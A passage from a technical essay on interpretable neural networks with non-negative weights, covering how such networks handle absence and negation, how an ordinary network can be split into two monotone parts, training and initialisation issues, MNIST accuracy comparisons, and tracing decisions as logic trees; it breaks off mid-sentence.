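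*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) cites a broader proof by Chorowski and Zurada that a non-negative network trained with softmax has an equivalent unconstrained form. It therefore replaces softmax with a one-vs-all scheme, in which each class has its own yes-or-no decision. The aim was to resist attackers who alter an image so that the network confidently classifies, for example, a cat as a potato. With softmax, enough added evidence for "potato" lowers the probability of "cat" even if the cat features remain. If the attacker must also lower a separate cat score that cannot fall when evidence is added, they have to remove cat features, which visibly damages the picture.

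"Without negation" therefore accurately describes an explanation of why 3 scored so high, but not of why the network chose 3 rather than 8, because the second explanation has to include the evidence for 8.

### Other ways for absence to return

The simplest way is to supply absence as an input. If a pixel's brightness $x$ runs from 0 to 1, a complement channel contains $1-x$. Raising one lowers the other, so no two different images are ordered any more, and monotonicity in the doubled input puts no limit on how the score depends on the original pixels. XOR, for instance, becomes

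$$
\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_1+(1-x_2)-1\big)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big((1-x_1)+x_2-1\big).
$$

With a complement channel, the L detector from the previous section could require blank paper just to the right of the top of the letter's upright, and would then reject an E.

Whether a task needs negation can depend on how its inputs are coded. *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* illustrates XOR with a deer that can safely eat green curved leaves and red straight ones, but not green straight or red curved ones. If one input is 1 for red and 0 for green, and a second is 1 for curved and 0 for straight, no monotone score can separate the safe leaves from the unsafe ones. If each of the four properties has its own input, the rule becomes "green and curved, or red and straight", which needs no negation.

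A complement channel remains easy to read when it stands for something a person can name, such as blank paper, but in photographs it often doesn't. A dark pixel may be part of a black dog, so a unit that relies on darkness may be responding to something present rather than to an absence. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to earlier work that equated absence with black pixels in pictures of digits.

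Zimmermann and Loho combined complements with subtraction by training pairs of networks on handwritten digits, with a class score of $g(x)-h(1-x)$. When all the weights in both networks are non-negative, brightening a pixel lowers $h(1-x)$, which raises the score. The score is therefore monotone again, but it no longer has to be convex. In a version with unconstrained first layers, they examined how brightening pixels in a picture of a 3 would change each class score. For the classes 6, 8 and 9, the strongest effects through $h$ lay between the arches of the 3, where extra ink would turn it into one of those digits. This evidence comes from a few example images in a simple dataset, and they could not establish the same division of roles in larger classifiers that they split after training.

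Leaving the first layer unconstrained is a second way to let the network respond to absence. With a weight of −1 and a bias of 1, that layer can compute $1-x$ itself, and it can also contain the edge kernel from the first section. The score is then monotone in the first layer's outputs but not in the pixels. With ReLU or maximum units, the score is still convex in the pixels, so a mid-grey patch cannot score higher than the average of the scores for a black patch and a white patch.

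*Exploiting Layerwise Convexity of Rectifier Networks with Sign Constrained Weights* (An, Boussaid and colleagues, 2017) proves a theorem about networks with one hidden layer of unconstrained weights and an output layer whose weights are all zero or negative. With the signs reversed to match a positively constrained network, the theorem is that the network can separate finite sets of "yes" and "no" examples if and only if no "yes" example is a weighted average of "no" examples. Each "yes" example can then have a hidden unit that responds to it and to none of the "no" examples, and the output unit combines these units with "or". Extra non-negative ReLU layers leave the score convex, so they do not let the network solve any more problems.

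They also prove that two hidden layers can separate any finite sets of examples that do not overlap, as *Sign Constrained Rectifier Networks with Applications to Pattern Decompositions* showed earlier for two classes. This result does not apply to networks with only non-negative weights, because it uses zero or negative weights above the first layer. First-layer outputs can therefore only reduce a second-layer unit's activation, which is a form of negation.

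Even when a first layer with unrestricted weights makes a function possible to compute, the network may need many layers. Bakaev and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with non-negative weights above the first layer needs depth $n-1$ to compute the maximum of $n$ numbers. For 16 numbers, that is 15 layers, whereas an ordinary network can do it in four by repeatedly taking the maximum of pairs.

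Normalisation is a third way, and it is easily overlooked. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. After training, the mean and standard deviation are fixed, so subtracting the mean only changes the bias. But the learned scale must not be negative, or it would reverse the sign of everything in the channel. Zimmermann and Loho also constrain this scale to be non-negative in their monotone models.

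Some other kinds of normalisation calculate the mean from the current image and subtract it, so each input inhibits all the others even though the network has no negative weights. For example, if fur has a value of 4 and wheel a value of 0, their mean is 2 and fur is reduced to 2. If wheel also rises to 4, the mean becomes 4 and fur drops to 0.

### Splitting an ordinary network into two monotone parts

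Since the difference of two monotone functions can express so much, it is possible to go the other way and split an ordinary network that someone has already trained. The method rests on an identity for a single unit with total excitation $a$ and total inhibition $b$:

$$
\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)=\max(a,b)-b.
$$

Both terms on the right are monotone and convex in $a$ and $b$. In the picture of a dog leaning out of a car, fur and snout added 12.5 to the input of the dog detector from the first section, and wheel and windscreen subtracted 12. Its output of 0.5 can be written as $\max(12.5,12)-12$. Without the snout, the output is $\max(8,12)-12=0$. The original unit returns only the zero, but the two terms still show the inhibition of 12.

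Zimmermann and Loho credit the identity to earlier work on optimisation and apply it layer by layer. They keep two streams with non-negative weights, one for each part. A positive weight feeds each stream into the same stream in the next layer, and a negative weight feeds each into the other. The network's output is $f=g-h$, where $g$ and $h$ are the outputs of the two streams. Every ReLU network is therefore exactly equal to the difference between two networks with non-negative weights and maximum units.

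The numbers grow quickly because nothing cancels along the way. Suppose the next unit has a bias of 3 and a weight of −2 on the dog detector. The original network computes $3-2\times0.5=2$. In the split version, the negative weight swaps the streams, so one receives $3+2\times12=27$ and the other receives $2\times12.5=25$. The difference is still 2, but the numbers being subtracted are much larger, and in a deep network their rounding errors can exceed the difference.

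Subtracting the same amount from both streams leaves their difference unchanged, so the pair 27 and 25 can become 2 and 0 before the next layer. Zimmermann and Loho recentre or rescale activations that grow too large, use high-precision arithmetic, and make small corrections with activations saved from the original network. Gradients, which measure how strongly each input affects the output, grow in the same way. To limit this growth, Zimmermann and Loho subtract a multiple $\alpha$ of the sum of the two streams' gradients at each layer. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 leaves the split gradients unchanged, and setting it to 0.5 gives a multiple of the original network's gradient. They mostly use values in between, such as 0.4, and acknowledge that the result no longer carries the same numerical information as a true gradient. One of their options for max pooling also gives up monotonicity and convexity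 for a simpler rule.

Even an exact split does not cleanly separate evidence for from evidence against. When inhibition exceeds excitation, the positive stream of the dog detector equals the inhibition, so a larger wheel increases the positive stream. The split is also not unique, because adding the same monotone convex function to $g$ and $h$ leaves $f$ unchanged. A statement such as "the positive stream responds to the wheel" therefore depends on the chosen split as well as on the network.

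### What trained networks use inhibition for

In theory, a network could use its negative weights only in ways that comparing positive scores would reproduce. In an early attempt to find out what these weights do, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) asked how a banana detector avoids responding to a duck's bill. One approach is to look at the images that inhibit a unit most. In the first convolutional layer of InceptionV1, these resemble the images that excite the unit but with the colours reversed, and people could learn to predict one kind from the other. In later layers, the pairing looked arbitrary and people could not learn to predict it. Hamblin and colleagues therefore studied "maximally tense images", in which strong excitation and inhibition nearly balance, because the unit would wrongly respond to them without its negative weights.

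They found two kinds of tense image for the curve detector. In some, the exciting and inhibiting curves were in different places. In others, excitation and inhibition came from the same place through different channels, which was harder to interpret. They also warned that inhibition does not always mean "not this pattern". When a network stores more features than it has units, unrelated features interfere with each other, and negative weights may only cancel that interference.

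Hesse and colleagues defined the "not this pattern" case more strictly. A unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit is usually built like the NOT from the previous section, except that another detected pattern can supply the excitation, in which case the unit computes "this pattern and not that one".

Hesse and colleagues first illustrated this with a motion detector whose weights they had set by hand, then with a small trained network. Images in class 1 contained a green pixel and images in class 2 did not, while the number of other pixels varied between 8 and 12 in both classes. The network had two layers of one-by-one convolutions, with ReLU and an average over the image. Its class 2 score received positive input from a channel that responded to red and blue, and negative input from one that responded to green, which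 is the construction just described. A standard attribution map for class 2 highlighted only the non-green pixels. To reveal the role of green, they had to explain the class 2 score on an image from class 1, where the green pixel received a negative attribution. After training, red pixels also lowered the class 1 score, although red was unrelated to the class.

Negative weights were convenient here but not necessary. If the other pixels contain no green, a network with non-negative weights can raise the class 1 score in response to green and give class 2 a small constant score. Class 2 then wins whenever green is absent, even though neither score increases in response to its absence.

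The effect was substantial in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image. The table gives the average activations for two convolutional networks.

| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
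|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating for the channel | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating for the channel | 0.94 | 0.03 |

A random patch reduced the activation by about a tenth, but the least activating patch reduced it by 68% in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50. Pasting a patch also covers part of the original picture, which could lower an activation even in a monotone network. The random patches control for this, and their effect was small.

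Hesse and colleagues then looked at channels in ResNet-50 that mattered for particular classes. Several responded to features of one dog breed and were inhibited by features of a similar one. For example, Leonberger features inhibited a channel important to Border collies. They present this as a qualitative pattern and illustrate it with three channels. This is the same problem as telling a 3 from an 8, except that the network does part of the comparison inside a channel, before it calculates any class score.

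The absence of a feature can also mislead a classifier. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign example had a coloured patch beside the lesion and no malignant example did. They then tested the networks on pictures with the patches beside the malignant lesions. An uncorrected network got 2% right. Training the network to rely less on the patch for the benign score raised this to 41%, but it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Training it to rely less on that as well raised accuracy to 59%, and on pictures without patches it matched a network trained on unbiased data, at 81%. In a network with non-negative weights, the patch could not lower the malignant score, but it could raise the benign score by just as much and so still make the network choose benign.

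## How the constraint is trained and what it costs in accuracy

Ordinary training does not keep weights above zero. Ghiasi-Shirazi (2017), in *Generalizing the Convolution Operator in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traces convolutional networks back to the neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima introduced in 1980. Each of its kernels was meant to be a template of the pattern it detected. In 1989, LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error. The kernels of networks trained this way had both negative and positive values.

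Training a network with non-negative weights requires a rule that keeps the weights at or above zero and initial weights that suit the rule. Both choices affect accuracy, so poor accuracy alone does not prove that the task needed negative weights.

### Ways to keep a weight non-negative

Training repeatedly computes the gradient $g$ of each weight $w$, the rate at which the error grows as the weight increases. It then moves the weight a small step the other way, from $w$ to $w-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The simplest way to enforce the constraint is clipping, which replaces any weight that has become negative with zero:

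$$
w\leftarrow\max(0,\;w-\eta g)
$$

The other common methods let training adjust a free parameter $v$ of any sign and compute the weight from it as $w=p(v)$, where $p$ never returns a negative number. The gradient for $v$ is then $p'(v)\,g$, where $p'$ is the slope of $p$. The resulting change in $v$ passes through $p$ again on its way to the weight, so one step changes the weight by about

$$
\Delta w\approx-\eta\,p'(v)^2\,g.
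$$

The table shows the effect for a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of −1, which calls for a larger weight.

| Method | Weight | Gradient for the free parameter | Step at w = 1 | Step at w = 0.01 | A weight at exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | $w$ itself | $g$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | can grow again |
| Absolute value | $\lvert v\rvert$ | $g$ or $-g$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | rarely occurs |
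| Square | $v^2$ | $2vg$ | 0.04 | 0.0004 | is stuck |
| Exponential | $e^v$ | $wg$ | 0.01 | 0.000001 | cannot occur |
| Softplus | $\ln(1+e^v)$ | $(1-e^{-w})g$ | 0.004 | 0.000001 | cannot occur |
| ReLU | $\max(0,v)$ | $g$ if $v>0$, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | is stuck |

The column for small weights matters most, because a unit with 576 inputs of about 1 must have an average weight of about 0.0017 for its weighted sum to also be about 1. Plain gradient descent barely moves weights this small with the exponential or softplus. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, remove much of this slowdown.

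Ghiasi-Shirazi chose the absolute value because it keeps the full size of the gradient. However, a step that should shrink a weight can carry $v$ past zero and make the weight larger. If $v$ is 0.01 and a step lowers it by 0.03, $v$ becomes −0.02 and the weight rises from 0.01 to 0.02.

ReLU behaves exactly like clipping until a weight reaches zero. After that it passes no gradient back, so the weight stays at zero even if the network would later benefit from a positive value. Zimmermann and Loho tried several of these functions, including softplus, the exponential and the square, and got the best test accuracy with ReLU, provided that they drew the free parameters from a normal distribution and took their absolute values. Taking absolute values probably matters because half the parameters would otherwise start out negative, leaving their weights stuck at zero from the start.

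A gentler approach is to add a penalty for negative weights to the error, which discourages them but may not remove them. Suppose the error alone is $\tfrac12(w+1)^2$, which is smallest at $w=-1$, and the penalty for a negative weight is $\tfrac92w^2$. The total is smallest where $w+1+9w=0$, at $w=-0.1$. A stronger penalty brings the weight closer to zero but never to zero itself, because the slope of a squared penalty vanishes there. A penalty proportional to the weight's size can hold it at exactly zero if the penalty's slope is large enough, here at least 1.

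This difficulty has come up with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input. *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data* notes that an earlier design still had negative weights despite its non-negativity constraint, and changes the cost function so that fewer remain. The guarantees of the previous section require every weight to be non-negative, because a single negative weight can let a pattern lower a score.

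Sign constraints can also help with training. With suitable signs, each unit is a convex or concave function of the layer below, which An and colleagues exploit using majorisation-minimisation (MM) algorithms. An MM algorithm minimises a simpler function that is never below the error and equals it at the current weights, so the true error cannot rise. Such upper bounds are easy to find for concave functions because these never rise above their tangents.

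### Thresholds without negative biases

The conjunction units in the second section rely on negative biases, which the definition in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* allows. Zimmermann and Loho constrain the biases too, along with the scale and shift of batch normalisation. Two parts of their networks can still supply the thresholds that negative biases would otherwise provide.

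One is the maxout unit, which computes two weighted sums and returns the larger. If all the weights in the second sum are zero and its bias is a positive constant $c$, the unit returns

$$
\max\Big(\sum_j w_jx_j,\;c\Big)=c+\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j w_jx_j-c\Big).
$$

With three inputs, weights of 1 and $c=2.5$, the output is 2.5 when at most two inputs are active and 3 when all three are. The unit is a conjunction with a baseline output of 2.5 instead of 0.

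Batch normalisation can also set a threshold, even when the learned shift is non-negative, because its stored mean acts as part of the bias after training. Finding the thresholds of such a network therefore requires looking at the stored means as well as the biases.

### Why positive signals explode

Training usually starts with He initialisation, which draws the weights of a unit with $n$ inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/n$. This variance keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer in ReLU networks, but only because positive and negative weights largely cancel. Taking the weights' absolute values removes this cancellation.

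A three-by-three kernel over 64 channels has 576 inputs. The standard deviation of its weights is $\sqrt{2/576}\approx0.059$, and the average of their absolute values is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times that, or about 0.047. If all the inputs have the same value, the sum is that value times

$$
n\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}=\sqrt{\frac{4n}{\pi}}\approx27.
$$

Ten such layers multiply a constant signal by about 2 × 10¹⁴. Gradients pass back through the same weights and grow in the same way.

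Zimmermann and Loho also saw this growth in a trained network. When they split VGG16, an ordinary classifier, into its two non-negative streams without stabilisation, activations in the late layers reached the order of 10¹⁸ and numerical errors the order of 10⁹.

Dividing the starting weights by 27 keeps the signal at the right size, but units with only positive weights all compute some kind of average of the same inputs, so they respond almost alike at the start. In fully connected layers of 576 units with positive starting weights of this kind and no biases, the responses of any two first-layer units have a correlation of about $2/\pi$, or 0.64, if the 576 inputs vary independently from image to image. In the second layer the correlation is 0.999, and each unit in effect measures the overall brightness of the image. A unit in the third layer therefore receives 576 nearly identical inputs,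 so all its weights get nearly the same gradient and training does little to differentiate them.

The exact figures will differ in a convolutional network because real pixels are not independent and each kernel covers only part of the image. But the cause is still that positive weights pass on what their inputs have in common and average out the differences.

### Remedies

Zimmermann and Loho start with small weights and apply weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Their convolutional network ends in three fully connected layers with 6,272, 1,024 and 256 inputs per unit. The scale of the weights matters because He initialisation with absolute values would make these layers multiply a constant signal by about 89, 36 and 18, or 58,000 in total.

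Ghiasi-Shirazi instead set the starting scale from the data. He adjusted the convolution layers until their outputs had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, trained for one epoch (one pass through the training images), and then rescaled the whole network so that the gradients reaching each layer had a suitable size. Because these layers have positive inputs and weights, their outputs can average zero only if a threshold is subtracted, so the network starts with thresholds near the typical amount of evidence.

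Batch normalisation keeps signals in range throughout training, but it does not make similar units different, since shifting and rescaling two channels leaves their correlation unchanged. Starting with sparse weights does make them different. If each unit begins with six non-zero weights placed at random among 576, two units share only 0.06 inputs on average. Skip connections may also help keep units different, because they carry each unit's own value past the averaging.

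Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*, use a training rule that makes units compete. A Hebbian rule strengthens the connection between two units that are active together, without sending an error back through the network. Theirs changes the weight from input $i$ to unit $j$ by

$$
\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,z_j\Big(x_i-\sum_k z_kw_{ik}\Big),
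$$

where $x_i$ is the input and $z_j$ the unit's activity, and additional steps keep the weights non-negative and normalise them. The sum is the part of the input that the active units already account for. Suppose the input is 1 and two units have activities of 1 and 0.5. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, they account for 0.8 of the input, and both weights grow. With weights of 0.9 and 0.8, they account for 1.3, and both weights shrink. An input that some units already represent well therefore offers little to the others, which discourages them from all learning the same average.

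The activation rule rescales the weighted sums in each hidden layer to run from 0 to 1. It subtracts the smallest sum from every sum and divides by the difference between the largest and the smallest. Sums of 270, 271 and 273 become 0, 0.33 and 1, and multiplying all three by 27 would give the same result. But the rule reintroduces inhibition in the way the previous section described for normalisation. If the largest sum rises to 276, the middle activation falls from 0.33 to 0.17. A network that uses this rule can therefore be non-monotone even if all its weights are non-negative.

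### Which layers to constrain

Constraining every layer gives the strongest guarantee, which is that making a pixel brighter can never lower a class score. The effect is most drastic in the first layer, which can no longer compare a pixel with its neighbours.

The vertical stroke detector from the second section shows the difficulty of doing without negative weights. It has three ones in a column and a threshold of 2.5, so a white stroke on black gives 3 and passes. A uniform light-grey patch of brightness 0.9 gives 2.7 and also passes, so the detector would detect strokes throughout a bright sky. Adding a column of −0.5 weights on each side fixes this, because the stroke still gives 3 but the grey patch gives 2.7 − 2.7 = 0.

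Leaving the first layer unconstrained allows kernels with negative weights there, while all later layers keep the constraint. Zimmermann and Loho call this kind of network input-convex. The basic features a reader has to interpret are then patterns like "a light stroke on a dark background" instead of "a bright pixel here", and the later layers still combine them without negation.

Some models constrain only the layers nearest the output. *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* (2024) restricts a feed-forward layer to positive weights and combines it with particular activation functions so that software can translate the layer into logic rules. It also sets thresholds automatically, so the inputs need not be yes-or-no values. *MonoNet* likewise places its monotone layers between high-level features and the outputs. The features themselves may still contain any amount of negation. Constraining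 only the last layer before a softmax does not restrict the predictions at all, as the door and shelf example showed.

The reverse arrangement constrains the convolution layers and leaves the fully connected layers unconstrained. Ghiasi-Shirazi used it to test whether kernels can work as plain templates. It suits that purpose but does not give a readable class score, because the fully connected layers can still subtract.

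### Accuracy on handwritten digits

Ghiasi-Shirazi's experiment is the older of two direct comparisons on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The network had two convolution layers, with 12 and 48 channels and five-by-five kernels, and trained for 30 epochs. Over 25 runs, the unconstrained version averaged 99.104% accuracy and the version with positive convolution weights 98.817%, or about 90 and 118 errors per 10,000 images. The gap is more than four times the 0.065-point spread reported for the unconstrained runs. Ghiasi-Shirazi concluded that negative weights have a remarkable role in the accuracy of such networks.

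In another test, he left the convolution layers at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the network, which still reached 98.245%. Training the kernels therefore adds less than a percentage point of accuracy on this dataset, and the positive kernels kept roughly two thirds of that gain. Because random kernels do so well on this task, it can show only a small part of the accuracy loss the constraint might cause on other tasks.

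Zimmermann and Loho compared more variants in 2026. They used a multilayer perceptron with three hidden layers of 800 units and a network with four convolution layers followed by three fully connected ones, both with maxout units. They trained each network ten times per variant, with different random seeds. The table gives the median test accuracy in per cent, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

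| Variant | Multilayer perceptron | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 98.39 (98.07–98.63) | 99.19 (98.61–99.44) |
| Non-negative except in the first layer | 98.36 (98.07–98.69) | 99.16 (98.86–99.27) |
| Non-negative in all layers | 98.30 (97.64–98.49) | 98.50 (98.19–98.79) |
| Difference of two unconstrained networks | 98.47 (98.19–98.72) | 97.94 (97.72–98.45) |
| Difference of two networks, each non-negative except in the first layer | 98.56 (98.33–98.96) | 97.94 (97.81–98.04) |
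| The same, second network sees the inverted image | 98.58 (98.41–98.84) | 98.17 (97.96–98.34) |
| Difference of two fully non-negative networks | 98.55 (98.23–98.71) | 98.06 (97.99–98.19) |
| The same, second network sees the inverted image | 98.54 (98.36–98.65) | 98.28 (98.17–98.54) |

For the single convolutional network, the full constraint raised the median number of errors from 81 to 150 in 10,000. Removing the constraint from the first layer lowered it to 84. Nearly all of the extra errors therefore came from constraining that layer, which takes the pixels as input, and this fits the argument about comparing neighbours. The best fully constrained run (98.79% accuracy) still beat the worst unconstrained one (98.61%).

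The multilayer perceptron lost almost no accuracy, making 170 errors with the constraint and 161 without it. Removing the constraint from its first layer made little difference. Even unconstrained, the perceptron was slightly less accurate, at 98.39%, than the fully constrained convolutional network, at 98.50%.

The last row tests monotonicity itself, because its class score $g(x)-h(1-x)$ never falls when a pixel gets brighter. The perceptron of this kind still reached 98.54%, slightly above the single unconstrained one. It had about twice as many weights, so the comparison is not like-for-like, but the result does show that a monotonic score can recognise digits as well as an ordinary one of similar design.

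*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) reports that adding non-negativity and sparsity constraints to a network did not reduce its accuracy on FMNIST-2, a set of small clothing pictures. The experiment combines the two constraints, so it cannot isolate the effect of non-negativity.

MNIST is the largest image dataset used in these studies to train and test a network with non-negative weights in every layer. Zimmermann and Loho got their ImageNet results by splitting VGG16 and ResNet18, which had been trained without the constraint, so those results don't show how well a constrained network would learn from photographs. There is reason to expect a larger loss of accuracy on photographs, where an object may be darker or lighter than its background. MNIST digits are light strokes on a black background, with few of the large bright areas that wrongly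 activated the stroke detector. Freeing the first layer might again recover much of the loss, but the digit experiments can't show whether it would.

### Lost expressive power or failed training

A constrained network can do worse because no choice of its weights gives the right answers, because training does not find the right weights, or because the weights that fit the training images work less well on new images. The previous section proved that a single score cannot represent some functions. But a classifier that compares scores is much less restricted, and an exact construction using the splitting method shows this.

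Splitting an ordinary network writes each class score as $s_c=g_c-h_c$, where both parts come from non-negative weights. As in the door and shelf example, adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. If that amount is the sum of all the subtracted parts, the new score of class $c$ is

$$
s_c+\sum_k h_k=g_c+\sum_{k\ne c}h_k,
$$

and nothing is subtracted any more. Suppose the split gives "door" 27 − 25 = 2 and "shelf" 20 − 19.5 = 0.5. Adding 25 + 19.5 to both gives 27 + 19.5 = 46.5 for "door" and 20 + 25 = 45 for "shelf". The lead is still 1.5, and the probabilities are still 82% and 18%.

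So for every ordinary ReLU classifier with a softmax there is a fully non-negative one that makes the same predictions, if it may use maxout units and about twice as many units per layer. The same holds for the maxout classifiers in the table, since Zimmermann and Loho also show how to split maxout units. The 99.19% of the unconstrained convolutional network is therefore within reach of a wider non-negative network in principle. Its constrained counterpart in the experiment had the original width, so limited size may explain part of the drop to 98.50%, and training or generalisation may explain the rest. (The construction also moves the evidence against "shelf" into the score for "door", which hardly makes that score easier to read.)

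The paired networks give clearer evidence that expressive power alone does not determine accuracy. The difference of two fully non-negative networks can compute everything that one of them can, because training could set the second network's output to zero. Yet the convolutional pair scored 98.06%, against 98.50% for the single network. The drop was larger without the constraint, from 99.19% for a single network to 97.94% for the difference of two. These losses must come from training or generalisation, and the sign constraint cannot be their main cause, since the unconstrained pair also lost accuracy. Zimmermann and Loho suspect that a single convolutional network has built-in tendencies that suit MNIST, and that pairing two networks removes them.

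Ghiasi-Shirazi took more care than most to rule out failed training. He chose the absolute value to preserve the size of the gradients, and he gave the unconstrained network the same kind of whole-network initialisation. The choice of initialisation changed the accuracy of unconstrained networks by up to 0.08 points in his 30-epoch runs, and by up to 0.14 points in longer runs with a higher learning rate for the convolution layers. Both figures are smaller than the 0.29 points he attributed to the constraint. But he later found that 30 epochs were too few for some of his other unusual networks, so he doubled the training time for those and for the ordinary networks. He does not report a longer run for the positive network, so slow training could still explain part of its lower accuracy.

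Neither study reports accuracy on the training images, although that figure would help to distinguish between the explanations. A network that classifies the training digits perfectly but does worse on new ones generalises poorly. If it cannot fit the training digits, either it lacks the capacity or training has not found the right weights. Starting training from a split copy of an ordinary network could show which of these is the cause.

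Inoue and colleagues compared their competitive Hebbian rule with backpropagation, including in shallow non-negative networks. The inputs were fixed embeddings, lists of numbers that pretrained networks had computed from the sound and pictures of video clips, rather than pixels. They were mainly interested in how compactly networks trained with each rule represent the information needed for the task. On that measure, the Hebbian networks scored in a similar range to the shallow non-negative ones. The rule did not improve accuracy uniformly, so these experiments don't show that competition between units would make a constrained image classifier more accurate.

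## How to trace a decision from the class score to the image

To explain why a positively constrained network gave an image a high class score, a reader can start at the score and work back through the layers. Every active unit either raised the score or had no effect on it, so the reader never has to weigh one part of the image against another. The procedure has six steps.

1. Take the class score and choose a level that the explanation has to account for, such as half the score.
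2. List the units that feed the score, with each unit's contribution (its weight times its activation), and cross out those that contribute nothing.
3. From the weights and threshold of each remaining unit, work out whether it is a conjunction unit, a disjunction unit or something in between.
4. Follow its active inputs down to the image. At a pooling layer, find the position with the largest value. At a convolutional layer, the place of a weight in the kernel gives the position in the map below.
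5. Write the result as a tree, with "and" or "or" at each branch and image positions at the tips.
6. Remove parts of the image and check that the score changes as the tree predicts.

Crossing out silent units is safe only because no weight is negative. Adler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on "or" pairs joined by "and", and the hidden units that detected a missing pair lowered the score for "yes". When all these units were silent, small positive weights elsewhere were enough to produce a "yes". Someone who traced only the active units would miss the reason for the answer.

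The third step takes some arithmetic when the weights differ. AIhub's *TELL* (2025), an article by one of the designers of transparent explainable logic layers, uses a unit with weights of 5, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 2.5. The reader sorts the weights from largest to smallest and adds them up until the total passes the threshold. The 5 passes alone, and the two 2s pass only together, so the unit means "the first input, or the second and third together". The search can stop extending a set once it passes, since more inputs can't lower the total.

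*Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* proves that a formula found this way is correct for every combination of yes-or-no inputs, so it describes the unit on all images, not just one. To read several layers together, the reader replaces each symbol with the formula of the unit that produced it. In a test with five inputs between 0 and 1, the correct answer was "yes" when the first input exceeded 0.5 and either the second exceeded 0.2 or the third exceeded 0.7. The formula from the best of fifteen training runs had the same structure, with cut-offs of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.70. Four competing methods produced only "the first input exceeds 0.5".

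With graded inputs, a reader can use each input's contribution in the image instead of its weight. If the first input of the unit with weights 5, 2 and 2 is 0.2 and the others are 1, the contributions are 1, 2 and 2. For this image only, the unit means "any two of the three".

### Tracing the L

The L detector from the second section found a vertical stroke and a horizontal stroke, combined them in an L unit and pooled the result to 0.5. Suppose the last layer multiplies this pooled value by 2, giving the class "L" a score of 1, and the explanation must account for a score of at least 0.5.

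The pooled value must then be at least 0.25, so the L unit, with its threshold of 1.5, must receive at least 1.75. Each stroke contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1, so both are needed and the unit is a conjunction. The L unit is active at only one position, where the upper left corner of its kernel lies on row 2, column 2. Its weight for vertical strokes is in that corner, so it leads to row 2, column 2 of the vertical map. Its weight for horizontal strokes is one step down and to the right, so it leads to row 3, column 3 of the horizontal map. Both entries mark the middle pixel of a stroke. Each stroke unit receives 3 from its three pixels and has a threshold of 2.5, so all three are needed and this unit is also a conjunction.

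```
Score for "L": 1
└─ OR over positions: L unit active at row 2, column 2
   └─ AND (threshold 1.5)
      ├─ vertical stroke, contribution 1
      │  └─ AND (threshold 2.5): column 2, rows 1, 2 and 3
      └─ horizontal stroke, contribution 1
         └─ AND (threshold 2.5): row 3, columns 2, 3 and 4
```

The tree predicts that the score will drop to 0 if any of the five inked pixels is blanked. Blanking the top pixel confirms this. The vertical stroke unit receives 2 and outputs 0, so the L unit receives only 1 and the score drops to 0. Blanking any of the other four pixels gives the same result. The tree also predicts that adding ink anywhere else will leave the score at 1 or higher.

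A gradient map of the same decision would mark the corner pixel as twice as important as the top pixel, although all five pixels are equally necessary. A small change in the top pixel's brightness changes the score at a rate of 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, while the corner pixel, which belongs to both strokes, has a rate of 8. Zimmermann and Loho found that positive gradients aligned precisely with the strokes of a digit. Such a map shows where the score is sensitive, but not which strokes are required together and which could replace one another.

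### Minimal sufficient sets

The L had no spare ink, so every pixel was necessary. Most images contain more evidence than a score needs, and the sixth step then has a second use, which is to find a sufficient set with nothing superfluous in it. Consider an L with a thick foot:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0&0\\0&1&1&1&0\\0&1&1&1&0\\0&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

The image contains two overlapping Ls, one a row below the other, and the score is again 1. We can find a minimal sufficient set for a level of 0.5 by removing the inked pixels one at a time and restoring a pixel only if its removal drops the score below 0.5.

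| Pixel removed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 2 | 1 | leave out |
| Row 2, column 2 | 0 | restore |
| Row 3, column 2 | 0 | restore |
| Row 3, column 3 | 1 | leave out |
| Row 3, column 4 | 1 | leave out |
| Row 4, column 2 | 0 | restore |
| Row 4, column 3 | 0 | restore |
| Row 4, column 4 | 0 | restore |

Eight evaluations leave the five pixels of the lower L, whereas a search through every possible subset would take 256.

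The method works because removing evidence never raises a monotone score. Suppose the reader removes a pixel, finds that the score is too low without it, and restores it. By the end, the reader has removed more pixels, so the score without that pixel would still be too low. The reader therefore never needs to revisit the decision to restore it.

Monotonicity also extends the result beyond the black background the reader tested. Black is the lowest value a pixel can have, so any other content in place of the missing pixels would give a score at least as high. The lower L therefore keeps the score above 0.5 whatever the rest of the image contains. With an ordinary network, a set of pixels that suffices against a black background might fail against a grey one.

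Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, developed the general version of this algorithm for classifiers whose classes have an order, such as school grades. In their example, a student has 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 0 for an optional project. The final mark is the larger of the project mark and
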